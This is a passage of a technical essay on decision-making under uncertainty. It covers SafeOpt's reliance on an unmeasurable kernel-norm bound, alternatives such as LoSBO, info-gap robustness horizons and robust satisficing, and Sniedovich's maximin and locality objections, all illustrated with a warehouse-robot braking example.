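Correcting a bound after each miss doesn't help if the first miss destroys the machine. An engineer tuning a controller on real hardware needs to know that a setting is safe before trying it, which requires an assumption about how results at different settings are related. For SafeOpt and similar algorithms, that assumption includes a limit on the norm of an unknown function, a constant that nobody can measure.

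### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

Suppose the warehouse robot's designer is tuning its brake gain, a number that sets how strongly the brakes respond. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of the clearance, the distance left between the stopped robot and the shelf. She knows one safe gain and wants to find the gain that leaves the most clearance, without a collision in any trial.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, estimates the clearance at untried gains by Gaussian process regression, which treats the clearances at different gains as correlated. A function called the *kernel* gives the correlation, which usually falls with the distance between two gains at a rate set by a *length scale*. For every gain, the regression gives a best estimate and a posterior standard deviation, which is small near gains already tried and large far from them. SafeOpt then draws a band β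 posterior standard deviations above and below the estimate. In a common version, the algorithm may try a gain only if the lower edge of the band is above the safety limit. It picks the most uncertain of the permitted gains that might be the best or might reveal new safe ones.

If the estimate at some gain is 0.30 m and the posterior standard deviation is 0.10 m, the lower edge is 0.10 m with β = 2, so SafeOpt may try that gain. Raising β to 4 moves the edge to −0.10 m, and SafeOpt is not allowed to try it.

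Fiedler, Menn, Kreisköther and Trimpe, in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take a valid β from a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(D/δ)).

Here B is an upper bound on the function's norm, R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the regression, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. D is a determinant computed from the gains tried so far. If the function belongs to the kernel's function space, then with probability at least 1 − δ the band contains it at every gain and after every trial. The designer can choose or compute most of these quantities and may know enough about her sensors to justify R, but she has no comparable source for B.

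### What the norm measures

The kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains sums of bumps shaped like the kernel, along with the limits of such sums. If the kernel has height 1, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function that changes sharply needs large positive and negative bumps close together, which mostly cancel but still make the norm large. With the squared exponential kernel, which is shaped like a normal curve, a function that rises from −1 to 1 has a norm of at least 1.4 if it rises over three length scales, at least 4.1 over half a length scale, and at least 20 over a tenth of one.

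A smaller norm therefore means that the function is smoother or, as *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) adds, more compatible with the kernel. The same function can have very different norms under different kernels. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) list norms for several simple functions under three kernels from the widely used Matérn family. Between −1 and 1, the wave sin(2πx) has norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7, respectively. The V-shaped function |x| has a norm of 1.53 under the first kernel and an infinite norm under the other two, although its slope is never steeper than 1.

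The clearance could have a similar kink at the gain where the brakes reach full force. So even if the designer knows that clearance never changes by more than 0.1 m per unit of gain, she can't deduce a limit on the norm.

### What happens when the constant is wrong

Most engineers who use SafeOpt don't compute β. Fiedler and colleagues found that published implementations fixed it at 2, 3 or 4, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review from September 2026, reports that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3.

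To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10, for which the theorem requires a β above 10. They drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each function and computed a band from each set with β = 2. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands failed to contain the function at some input, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This large spread implies that the result depended mostly on the function, with nearly every band failing for some functions and almost none for others. The measurements all came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered −2 to 2, so many of the failures may have been far from any data.

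A band can also be wrong without causing an accident, because SafeOpt might never try a setting where it is wrong. The team therefore ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Performance in the table is how far the final setting's value had moved from the safety limit towards the best possible value.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
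|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO, which uses no norm bound | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With β fixed at 2, the worst function had 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. With a norm bound a quarter of the true value, the average rate of unsafe runs across functions was below the permitted 1%, but the worst function had 1,338 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The theorem guarantees a rate of at most 1% for each function separately, which matters to an engineer who has one machine and can't average its risk with that of 99 others.

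A correct norm bound isn't enough if the kernel is wrong. When the team gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, violations occurred in 943 of 10,000 runs on one function.

### The case against relying on the norm

SafeOpt is meant for situations where even one violation has very serious consequences, so B has to be right before the first trial and can't be adjusted in a practice phase. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that is high for rapid oscillations. These descriptions explain what makes a norm large, but they found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a value for B.

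Choosing a very high value doesn't solve the problem, because a designer who doesn't know what norm is typical can't tell which value would be cautious. The researchers conclude that a method for hard safety requirements should use only assumptions that practitioners can interpret and judge.

Engineers have nevertheless used SafeOpt successfully on quadrotors, pendulums and legged robots. Fiedler and colleagues accept this record but regard it as evidence of "cautious" behaviour, which is weaker than a guarantee. They object to the use of the theorem in practice, because the theorem is correct for any function whose norm is within the bound. Researchers continue to build on it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, handles many kinds of measurement noise but still assumes a known norm.

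### A bound on the rate of change

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It assumes that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, and that no measurement is wrong by more than E. After measuring a value y at one setting, LoSBO treats another setting at distance d as safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ safety limit.

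This reasoning extended the robot's measured shortfall from a 10 kg load to a 15 kg load, with an allowance of E for measurement error.

Suppose the designer measures a clearance of 0.30 m at a gain of 4, with an error of at most 0.02 m, and assumes that clearance changes by at most 0.1 m per unit of gain. Every gain from 1.2 to 6.8 is then safe. If the true limit is 0.2 m per unit, only gains from 2.6 to 5.4 are sure to be safe, and the robot could hit the shelf at a gain that LoSBO permits.

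LoSBO still uses Gaussian process regression to decide which safe setting to try next, but an error in the regression can only slow the search, so the designer can adjust β freely. The original SafeOpt already assumed a known L, so LoSBO removes one assumption and adds another, a strict limit on the noise. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach.

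LoSBO had no violations in the tests and performed best, but the researchers had computed L from the test functions and added 10%. The comparison shows how useful a correct L is but does not test what happens when L is too small.

L has units an engineer can understand, here metres of clearance per unit of gain, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Measuring L on the machine would require trials at settings that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

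Those may be the settings where the function is steepest. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues describe a system that multiplies its error by a number *a* at every step. Over 100,000 steps, an error of 1 mm shrinks to almost nothing if *a* is 0.9999 and grows to about 22 m if *a* is 1.0001. A value of L large enough to cover this jump would hardly let LoSBO move from its starting point. The rate-of-change assumption is still an improvement because engineers can argue about L using physics and simulations, but they would need to know how the machine behaves near instability.

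### Estimating the norm from data

Data alone can only put a lower limit on the norm. A computer can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through a set of exact measurements, and the real function's norm is at least that large. It could be much larger if the real function has a spike between two measurements.

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to find an upper bound on the unknown function's norm by generating thousands of random functions that fit the measurements, averaging their norms and adding a margin for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, the bound was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The method assumes that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true norm. Those norms depend on a limit the user sets on the size of the functions' bumps. The researchers acknowledge that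 the assumption can fail if this limit is too low, the true norm is very large and there are few measurements.

The 2025 method by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and takes roughly the 80th largest, or a neural network's estimate if that is higher. This gives 99% confidence that the result is at least the true norm with probability 90%. In a test on 200 functions, the result was too low twice. But the researchers built both the test functions and the random functions by adding up randomly placed bumps, so the test is weak evidence that the method works for machines whose functions arise differently.

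This guarantee assumes that the real function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this "implies a sampling oracle", since nobody has access to the distribution the real function came from. They reply that assuming a norm bound in advance also restricts what the real function can be, and that their method at least uses the data. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to make better guesses, but the guarantee still depends on an unknown distribution instead of an unknown constant.

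In May 2026, Wenzel, Fiedler and Tokmak proposed a method for estimating the norm of a function that a computer can evaluate exactly and safely. It measures the function on finer and finer grids, tracks how the norm of the smoothest fit rises, and extrapolates to the limit. The estimates were very accurate for functions with known norms. Their second algorithm was designed to give an upper bound, but in one case it estimated 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. The error is tiny, but it shows that the algorithm doesn't guarantee an upper bound, although they write that it always gave one in their tests.

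The method assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. An engineer can partly check this, because the norms of the fits grow without limit if the function isn't in the kernel's space. The difficulty is getting enough values of the function, since the experiments used up to 513 noise-free points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Sampling this densely is feasible for someone replacing a slow control program with a fast approximation, the application that Wenzel and colleagues tested. It would make no sense for the robot, because the designer would have to try thousands of brake gains, including the dangerous ones, before she could tell which were safe.

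### Replacing the norm with a model of random functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. The engineer specifies how to generate random functions, which can include sudden jumps. The software draws many functions, adjusts each to fit the measurements, and takes the highest and lowest values at each setting as the edges of the band. In an example with 1,000 settings, standard theory required 21,338 random functions for a band that contains the real function with probability 90%. A newer theory, based on how many of the functions touch the edge of the band, required 674.

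The team tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motorised arm balances a rod upright. The algorithm tuned two controller gains over 20 trials. It had to keep the arm within 90 degrees of its starting position and the rod within 45 degrees of vertical. No trial broke either limit, and the rod swayed much less by the end.

The theorem guarantees at least a 90% probability of safety in each trial, so 20 trials could include two failures on average. Even if the trials were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The experiment shows that the method works on real hardware, but 20 trials are too few to confirm the stated probability.

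The theorem requires the real function to behave like another random draw from the engineer's recipe, and to keep doing so each time the recipe is adjusted to new data. An engineer can plot some random functions from a recipe and reject it if they look absurd, which is easier than judging whether a norm should be 5 or 50. But plausible plots don't establish a probability of 90%, and Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong recipe to future work.

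### Accepting some violations

Online conformal methods can avoid assumptions about the function's shape, but they allow some misses. With a 5% target, the adaptive rule described earlier allows up to 56 misses in 1,000 trials, which is close to the target, but up to seven in a 20-trial tuning run.

The designer then has to assume that she can tolerate the violations, and that she has a safe setting to return to when the band becomes infinitely wide. She can often know whether both are true. Fiedler and colleagues note that a crash during robot training sometimes means only a failed run, and that accepting a few crashes allows a less cautious search and better results. If the shelf is padded with foam, a better brake gain may be worth seven collisions. But researchers have also used SafeOpt to adjust deep brain stimulation, where a violation can harm a patient.

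## Info-gap theory and choosing a target instead of a radius

A designer often knows which results she can accept long before she can justify a radius or a norm bound. She can measure how much room the aisle leaves for stopping, even if nobody knows how slippery the floor might get. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for engineers who have neither a trustworthy probability distribution nor a reliable worst case. The engineer chooses the worst acceptable result and computes how large the assumed set can become without allowing a worse one, rather than fixing the set's size and computing the worst result.

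### A family of sets with no fixed size

An info-gap model surrounds an estimate of the uncertain quantity with a family of sets U(h), one for every h ≥ 0. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, gives two properties that all these families share:

- **Contraction:** U(0) contains only the estimate.
- **Nesting:** U(h) is inside U(h′) whenever h is smaller than h′.

For a beam with an uncertain load, U(h) might contain every load profile that stays within h newtons per metre of the estimate. For the warehouse robot, the estimated braking shortfall is w = 0, and U(h) contains the shortfalls from 0 to h. The number h works like a radius, but the designer doesn't choose it. Ben-Haim calls it the horizon of uncertainty and treats it as unknown, so the family of sets has no largest member.

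Let R(q, u) be the result of decision q when the uncertain quantity is u. If small results are better, as with stopping distances, and r is the largest acceptable result, then

ĥ(q, r) = max { h : R(q, u) ≤ r for every u in U(h) }.

A decision's *robustness horizon* is the largest error in the estimate at which the decision still meets its requirement. If the decision fails even when the estimate is right, its horizon is zero.

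### Two braking plans

Suppose the designer has two ways to stop the robot from 2 m/s. Plan A brakes at 4 − w m/s², as before, and stops in 2/(4 − w) metres. Plan B brakes at 3 − w/2 m/s² and stops in 2/(3 − w/2) metres. If the estimate of w = 0 is right, plan A stops in 0.50 m and plan B in 0.67 m, so plan A looks better.

Both distances grow with w, so the worst shortfall in U(h) is h itself. Setting each distance equal to the allowed distance d and solving for h gives

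ĥ(A) = 4 − 2/d and ĥ(B) = 6 − 4/d.

| Allowed distance (m) | Shortfall that plan A tolerates (m/s²) | Shortfall that plan B tolerates (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Plan A is more robust if the robot has to stop within 0.8 m, and plan B is more robust if it has 1.25 m. The designer ranked the plans without choosing a radius, but the ranking depends on the required stopping distance. Ben-Haim calls this change in ranking a preference reversal. It happens when the option that looks better under the estimate is also more sensitive to errors in the estimate.

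Ben-Haim therefore says that the theory doesn't determine a unique rational decision. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (2001), he adds that people usually try several values of the requirement during the analysis instead of committing to one beforehand. This makes sense for a warehouse that is still being designed, where widening the stopping space from 0.8 m to 1 m would let plan A tolerate another 0.5 m/s² and plan B another 1.0 m/s². If the shelf is already bolted to the floor, the designer has only one requirement to consider.

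### How wrong the estimate may be

Plan A's horizon of 1.5 follows from its braking formula and the 0.8 m limit, so it would be the same on dry concrete and on ice. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) distinguishes how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable from how wrong it actually is. Worst-case optimization depends on the second, because someone has to state the greatest possible error. The robustness horizon measures only the first, and Ben-Haim says that it "reveals nothing about how wrong the analyst in fact is or could be".

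The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the designer does know that w never exceeds 3. Plan B is then the worst-case choice, because it needs at most 1.33 m while plan A could need 2 m. But if the shelf is 0.8 m away, both plans hit it at w = 3, and plan A avoids it over a wider range of shortfalls, which makes it the info-gap choice. Ben-Haim uses cases like this to distinguish his theory from worst-case optimization, although critics argue that the horizon is itself a worst-case calculation.

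In this example, plan A is also at least as likely to succeed as plan B under any probability distribution, because plan A succeeds whenever w is at most 1.5 and plan B only when w is at most 1.0. Ben-Haim proves this for any result that moves in one direction as a single unknown number grows, provided that the requirement has only an upper or only a lower limit. The designer can therefore choose plan A without knowing the distribution, but she doesn't learn how likely it is to succeed. For example, if every stop has w = 2, both plans always fail.

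The argument can fail with several unknowns. Suppose instead that plan A is vulnerable only to wet floors, with a horizon of 1.5, and plan B only to hot brakes, with a horizon of 1.0. If wet floors often reduce deceleration by 2 m/s² and heat never reduces it by more than 0.5 m/s², plan B is far more likely to succeed despite its smaller horizon. A second theorem by Ben-Haim allows several unknowns, but it requires the info-gap model to scale their variability correctly.

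A robustness horizon gives a safety engineer a theorem such as "if w is at most 1.5, plan A stops within 0.8 m". She still needs evidence that w doesn't exceed 1.5, but she doesn't have to find the largest possible shortfall. That evidence may be much easier to get if the brakes and the floor are good.

### Why a prediction has no robustness

If the designer requires plan A to stop within 0.50 m, exactly the distance predicted from the estimate, its horizon is zero because any shortfall makes it fail. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing. It holds for every decision when the requirement equals the predicted result.

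Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, gives the example of a beam fixed at one end. For a given mass and a uniform load, a straight taper gives the lowest possible maximum stress. If the engineer then sets the permitted stress at that minimum, the slightest overload violates the requirement. Ben-Haim concludes that engineers should ask for adequate performance and use their remaining freedom to maximize robustness. He calls this *robust satisficing*, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for meeting a minimum requirement instead of seeking the best result.

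In the beam example, though, the taper that minimizes the predicted stress is also the most robust shape at every stress limit. The engineer can therefore gain robustness without changing the shape, by relaxing the stress limit or using more material. According to Ben-Haim's formula, setting the limit at twice the minimum stress lets the beam carry up to twice the estimated load. To tolerate a 50% overload at the original stress limit, a beam of the same shape must be about 22% heavier.

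### Opportuneness

Errors in an estimate can also be favourable. Ben-Haim's *opportuneness function* gives the smallest error that would make a very good result possible. If a result of s or less would be a windfall, then

β̂(q, s) = min { h : R(q, u) ≤ s for some u in U(h) }.

A small value is better here, because a small error is then enough to produce the windfall. Suppose the designer now estimates a shortfall of 1, which could be wrong in either direction, and would count stopping within 0.6 m as a windfall. Plan A achieves this if the shortfall is 0.33 below the estimate. Plan B needs 0.67 m even with perfect brakes, so no error is large enough, and its opportuneness value is infinite. If the requirement is 1.25 m, plan B is more robust and plan A is more opportune.

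Ben-Haim says most people resolve such conflicts by ranking their options on robustness and using opportuneness for fine-tuning. In a safety case, opportuneness adds nothing, because the possibility of an unusually short stop doesn't prevent a collision.

### Robust satisficing with probability distributions

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, set a target for the expected loss instead of a limit on a single result. For a target τ, they look for the decision x with the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

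E_P ℓ(x, Z) ≤ τ + k × Δ(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

Here P̂ is the nominal distribution, usually the recorded data, and Δ is a distance such as the Wasserstein distance. The number k is the decision's *fragility*, the most its expected loss can exceed the target per unit of distance from P̂. An ordinary ambiguity set gives no guarantee beyond its radius, but this guarantee weakens gradually as the true distribution moves away from P̂.

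When P equals P̂, the distance is zero, so the target can't be lower than the lowest average loss achievable on the data. The designer can therefore set the target as an acceptable increase over that minimum, such as 10%. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which applies the method to sales, suggests DRO for sellers who want to maximize worst-case revenue and robust satisficing for those who have a revenue target.

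A smaller fragility doesn't mean that a decision meets its target over a greater distance. As an example, we use the robot's log of 27 stops at w = 0 and three at w = 2, assume that w never exceeds 3, and set a target of 0.75 m for the average stopping distance.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the log | 0.55 m | 0.70 m |
| Wasserstein distance at which the worst average reaches 0.75 m | 0.30 | 0.18 |
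| Worst average at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 | 0.65 m | 0.73 m |
| Worst average at a Wasserstein distance of 1 | 1.10 m | 0.93 m |
| Fragility k | 0.45 | 0.21 |

An info-gap analysis that uses Wasserstein distance as its horizon selects plan A, because plan A meets the target under larger changes in the distribution. Robust satisficing selects plan B, because its average grows more slowly in the worst case. DRO selects plan A at any radius below 0.4 and plan B at any radius above it.

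Both fragilities come from the most distant distribution, in which every stop has w = 3. A designer who considers that distribution absurd might prefer plan A, which does better in the log and after the small shift caused by polishing the floor. The fragilities also depend heavily on the cap on w. Raising it from 3 to 3.9 increases plan A's fragility from 0.45 to about 9, but plan B's only from 0.21 to 0.31. Robust satisficing removes the need to choose a radius, but here the designer still has to justify the cap.

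### Comparisons with distributionally robust optimization

In some problems, the two methods give the designer the same plans to choose from. For the electricity buyer, DRO minimizes the average recorded cost plus r times the length of the vector of orders, and that length is the plan's fragility. Robust satisficing picks the plan with the shortest vector among those whose average recorded cost is within the target. If the permitted plans form a convex set, varying the target produces essentially the same plans as varying the radius r.

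The target's advantage is that the buyer can understand it. She may know how much she can afford for a day's electricity, but she probably wouldn't know what Wasserstein radius to choose. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) describes an interpretable radius as hard to choose in practice, and *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) cites the target's interpretability as one reason robust satisficing has spread to other fields.

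Performance has differed on other problems. Long, Sim and Zhou found that their method did better on new data, by several measures, when they tested it on a portfolio problem and a network lot-sizing problem (deciding how much stock to hold at each location). *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that the solutions in their experiments dominated those from data-driven robust optimization. It also describes a study of prediction problems by Sim and colleagues, in which robust satisficing generally did better when cross-validation chose both the target and the radius.

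Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, reported lower risks for wine investments and product pricing, with larger gains when data were scarce. They compared their method with making a forecast and then optimizing as if it were correct, so the results show the value of robustness in general but not an advantage over DRO.

Melvyn Sim, one of the method's inventors, worked on all of these experiments. The experiments measured performance on new data, not whether certificates were valid. Setting the target by cross-validation also removes much of its appeal, because the designer no longer chooses it for its meaning.

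A target for an average doesn't limit individual stops. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a version for individual outcomes, which limits how far the actual cost can exceed the target in proportion to a conformal score that measures the forecast's error. If a decision meets the target for every possible outcome, its fragility is zero and the result is an ordinary worst-case guarantee.

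### Limited violations outside an inner set

Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors developed another way to avoid a hard edge, the *globalized robust counterpart*. As *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) explains, the designer chooses an inner set Z, where the requirement must hold, and a larger set of everything physically possible. Outside Z the decision may violate the requirement, but only in proportion to the distance from Z:

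R(q, u) ≤ r + α × dist(u, Z) for every physically possible u.

The distance is zero inside Z, so the original requirement applies there in full. Outside Z, α limits how quickly the result may worsen as the distance grows.

Suppose the robot must stop within 0.8 m for shortfalls up to 1 m/s², and shortfalls up to 3 m/s² are physically possible. Both plans meet the requirement in the inner set. At w = 3, which is 2 m/s² outside that set, plan A exceeds the 0.8 m limit by 1.2 m and plan B exceeds it by 0.53 m. Plan A therefore requires an α of at least 0.6, while plan B requires only 0.27. A designer who allows an α of at most 0.3 must choose plan B, even though plan A has the larger robustness horizon for the same 0.8 m requirement.

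If the shelf is 0.8 m away, a shortfall of 3 still causes a collision under either plan. The robot hits the shelf at about 1.3 m/s with plan B and 1.5 m/s with plan A. The lower speed is useful if the damage depends on speed, but not if the shelf holds something the robot must never touch.

Other researchers have applied the idea to probability distributions. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022) uses an ellipsoid around the estimated mean as its inner set and permits violations outside it in proportion to the distance from the set. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) instead limits regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one the designer could have made with hindsight. Its guarantee weakens smoothly as the prediction error grows.

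### What the designer still has to choose

| Method | What the designer chooses | What the method computes |
|---|---|---|
| Info-gap theory | Estimate, shape of the nested sets, requirement | The largest error each decision tolerates |
| Robust satisficing | Nominal distribution, distance measure, possible outcomes, target | The decision with the lowest fragility |
| Globalized robust counterpart | Inner and outer sets, distance measure, requirement, α | Decisions whose violations stay within the limit |

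With one unknown, a different estimate may not affect the ranking. When the robot has 1.25 m to stop, moving its estimate from w = 0 to w = 1 reduces both plans' horizons by 1, so plan B is still more robust. With several unknowns, a new estimate can bring one plan closer to failure and another further from it, so the ranking can change.

The distance measure must put different kinds of error on one scale. Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola (2012), in *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB*, analysed a tuberculosis model with seven uncertain rates. Each rate had an error weight, typically half the width of a published interval, which set how far the rate could move per unit of h. One unit allowed a slow relapse rate to move by 50% of its estimate and the HIV infection rate by 267%. Other weights would have given different horizons and might have favoured different health policies. *Interpreting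 PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* describes such a weight as a judgement about the likely size of the error, not its maximum.

Past data can help set the scale. In an investment example, Ben-Haim used the historical covariances of returns to shape the nested sets. The robustness horizon is then the number of historical standard deviations by which a portfolio's predicted return exceeds the required return. An investor can interpret that number more easily than a horizon built from seven weights, but it measures future surprises on a scale taken from past returns.

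The requirement is the easiest choice to defend when it has a physical meaning, as with the distance to a shelf. In the tuberculosis study, the model predicted that cases would fall to 2.1% of the initial population after ten years. A limit set at that prediction has zero robustness, so a health authority that wants any protection against error must accept a higher limit, based on how many additional cases it will tolerate.

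## The dispute over info-gap theory

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, thinks that info-gap theory is neither new nor suited to its purpose. His *maximin objection* is that the robustness horizon is an old worst-case calculation under a new name. His *locality objection* is that the calculation examines only conditions around an estimate, although Ben-Haim offers the theory to people whose estimate may be very poor. Sniedovich (2022) dates both objections to a report he wrote in 2006. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he describes a campaign to stop the theory spreading in Australia and calls the theory "voodoo decision theory", though his arguments are more careful than that label suggests.

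### The robustness horizon as a maximin problem

The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from 1945, ranks decisions by their worst outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is best. The decision-maker chooses d, an imaginary opponent called Nature chooses the worst state s from a set S(d), and the decision-maker receives f(d, s). The rule is to solve

max over d of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) ].

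Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, gives a short proof that info-gap's robustness model is a case of this rule:

1. The decision-maker chooses both a decision q and a horizon h.
2. Nature chooses the uncertain quantity u from the set U(h).
3. The payoff is h if the result R(q, u) meets the requirement, and minus infinity if it doesn't.

For a given decision q and a given h, the worst payoff is h if every u in U(h) meets the requirement, and minus infinity otherwise. The best h for q is therefore the largest one for which every u in U(h) meets the requirement, which is the robustness horizon of q. If the decision-maker also chooses q, the best choice is the decision with the largest robustness horizon.

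For the warehouse robot with 0.8 m to stop, plan A and h = 1.5 give a payoff of 1.5. If the designer tries h = 1.6, Nature chooses a shortfall of 1.6, the robot hits the shelf, and the payoff is minus infinity.

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, also identifies the robustness horizon with the *radius of stability*, a measure that dates from about 1960. The radius of stability is the size of the largest ball around a nominal value in which a system stays stable. Replacing "stays stable" with "meets its requirement" gives the robustness horizon.

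### What Ben-Haim concedes

In an FAQ, Ben-Haim (2010) argues that info-gap and maximin can't be the same strategy because they sometimes choose differently. For the robot with w at most 3 and 0.8 m to stop, maximin selected plan B and info-gap selected plan A.

Sniedovich replies on his website, the Info-Gap Center, that this compares info-gap with only one maximin model, in which the set is fixed and the payoff is the reward itself. Info-gap can differ from that model and still be a maximin model, just as two quadratic functions can have different values at the same point. Ben-Haim also says that maximin requires a known worst case, whereas info-gap's sets usually grow without limit. But the proof requires a worst case only within U(h), for the h the decision-maker chose.

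In the same document, Ben-Haim grants that maximin can always describe the choices of someone who uses info-gap, provided the observer assumes that this person believes in a suitable limit on the error. If w is at most 1.5, for example, plan A needs at most 0.8 m and plan B up to 0.89 m, so an ordinary worst-case analysis also selects plan A. He still maintains that the designer can't decide to believe that w is at most 1.5 just because that would make plan A acceptable. This is correct, and Sniedovich's proof doesn't contradict it.

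Sniedovich is therefore right about the mathematical relation between info-gap theory and Wald's rule, but that relation doesn't show that the method makes bad choices. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he says the flaw is letting one estimate and its neighbourhood represent the whole range of possibilities. He doesn't object to using Wald's rule, since robust optimization uses it extensively and properly.

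### The locality objection

This objection has three premises:

1. Info-gap theory is for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be badly wrong and nobody can say that the truth is more likely to be near it than far away.
2. The horizon depends only on conditions between the estimate and the nearest failure.
3. Conditions near a poor estimate don't represent the whole range.

Sniedovich concludes that a decision with the largest horizon is not necessarily robust over the range as a whole.

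Ben-Haim's writing supports the first premise. He recommends the theory for cases where "our best models and data are highly uncertain", and says that an info-gap model does not specify which values are likely. Sniedovich proves the second premise, showing that the largest horizon is the same whether the range of possibilities ends just past that horizon or goes on forever.

Sniedovich illustrates the third premise with an investor who splits a budget between two assets and needs a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the info-gap choice is to put 60% in the first asset, with a horizon of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the choice is to put half in each, with a horizon of 14.1. The example shows that the choice can depend strongly on the estimate, and someone whose estimates are guesses has no reason to prefer one answer to the other. It doesn't show that another split would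 have been safer, because every split fails on exactly half of the unbounded plane of possible returns.

### A plan that fails in one narrow band

A different pair of braking plans shows the locality problem on its own. The shortfall can be anything from 0 to 4 m/s², and the estimate is 0. Plan A starts braking 1 m from the shelf, so it is safe up to a shortfall of 2 and fails above that. Plan C starts braking 0.67 m away, which is enough for shortfalls up to 1.0. It also has a backup brake that can stop the robot at any shortfall, but the sensor triggers it only when the shortfall exceeds 1.1. Plan C therefore fails only when the shortfall is above 1.0 but no more than 1.1.

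Info-gap theory ranks plan A above plan C because plan A has a horizon of 2 and plan C has a horizon of 1. But plan A is safe on half of the range, while plan C is safe on 97.5% of it.

Plan A is more likely to succeed only if a shortfall above 2 is less likely than one between 1.0 and 1.1. The table shows how often each plan fails under three assumptions about the shortfall.

| Distribution of shortfalls | Plan A fails | Plan C fails |
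|---|---|---|
| Equally likely from 0 to 4 | 50% | 2.5% |
| Density falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at 4 | 25% | 3.7% |
| Exponential with mean 0.3 | 0.13% | 1.0% |

In the second row, small errors are more likely than large ones, but plan C is still much better. The info-gap ranking holds only if probability falls steeply with distance from the estimate. With an exponential distribution, plan A is the better choice only if the average shortfall is below about 0.55, and a designer who knows that already has a fairly good estimate.

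The ranking is also reasonable for a designer who needs a proof and expects evidence of the form "w is at most r". If brake inspections establish that w is at most 1.5, she can prove that plan A is safe, but plan C could still fail. Both plans are safe for r up to 1, and neither has a guarantee for r above 2. She can also see from the horizon where plan C first fails, and she can make it safe over the whole range by setting the backup brake to engage at 1.0.

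The objection doesn't affect the earlier comparison of plans A and B. Their stopping distances always increase with w, so the plan with the larger horizon succeeds wherever the other does. Plan C lacks this property because it fails at 1.05 but works at 1.2. The philosopher Jan Sprenger gave a similar warning about climate science and other fields with non-linear dynamics in a 2011 draft, which Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Sprenger wrote that the conditions in which an action is acceptable may form an irregular region in these fields, which can make the robustness function misleading.

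Sniedovich advises repeating the analysis from other estimates, which is a partial remedy. From an estimate of 3, plan A fails even if the estimate is right, while plan C tolerates an error of 1.9. This reverses the ranking, so the designer learns that it depends on the estimate, but she still has to decide which estimates to take seriously.

### Whether a large horizon is still local

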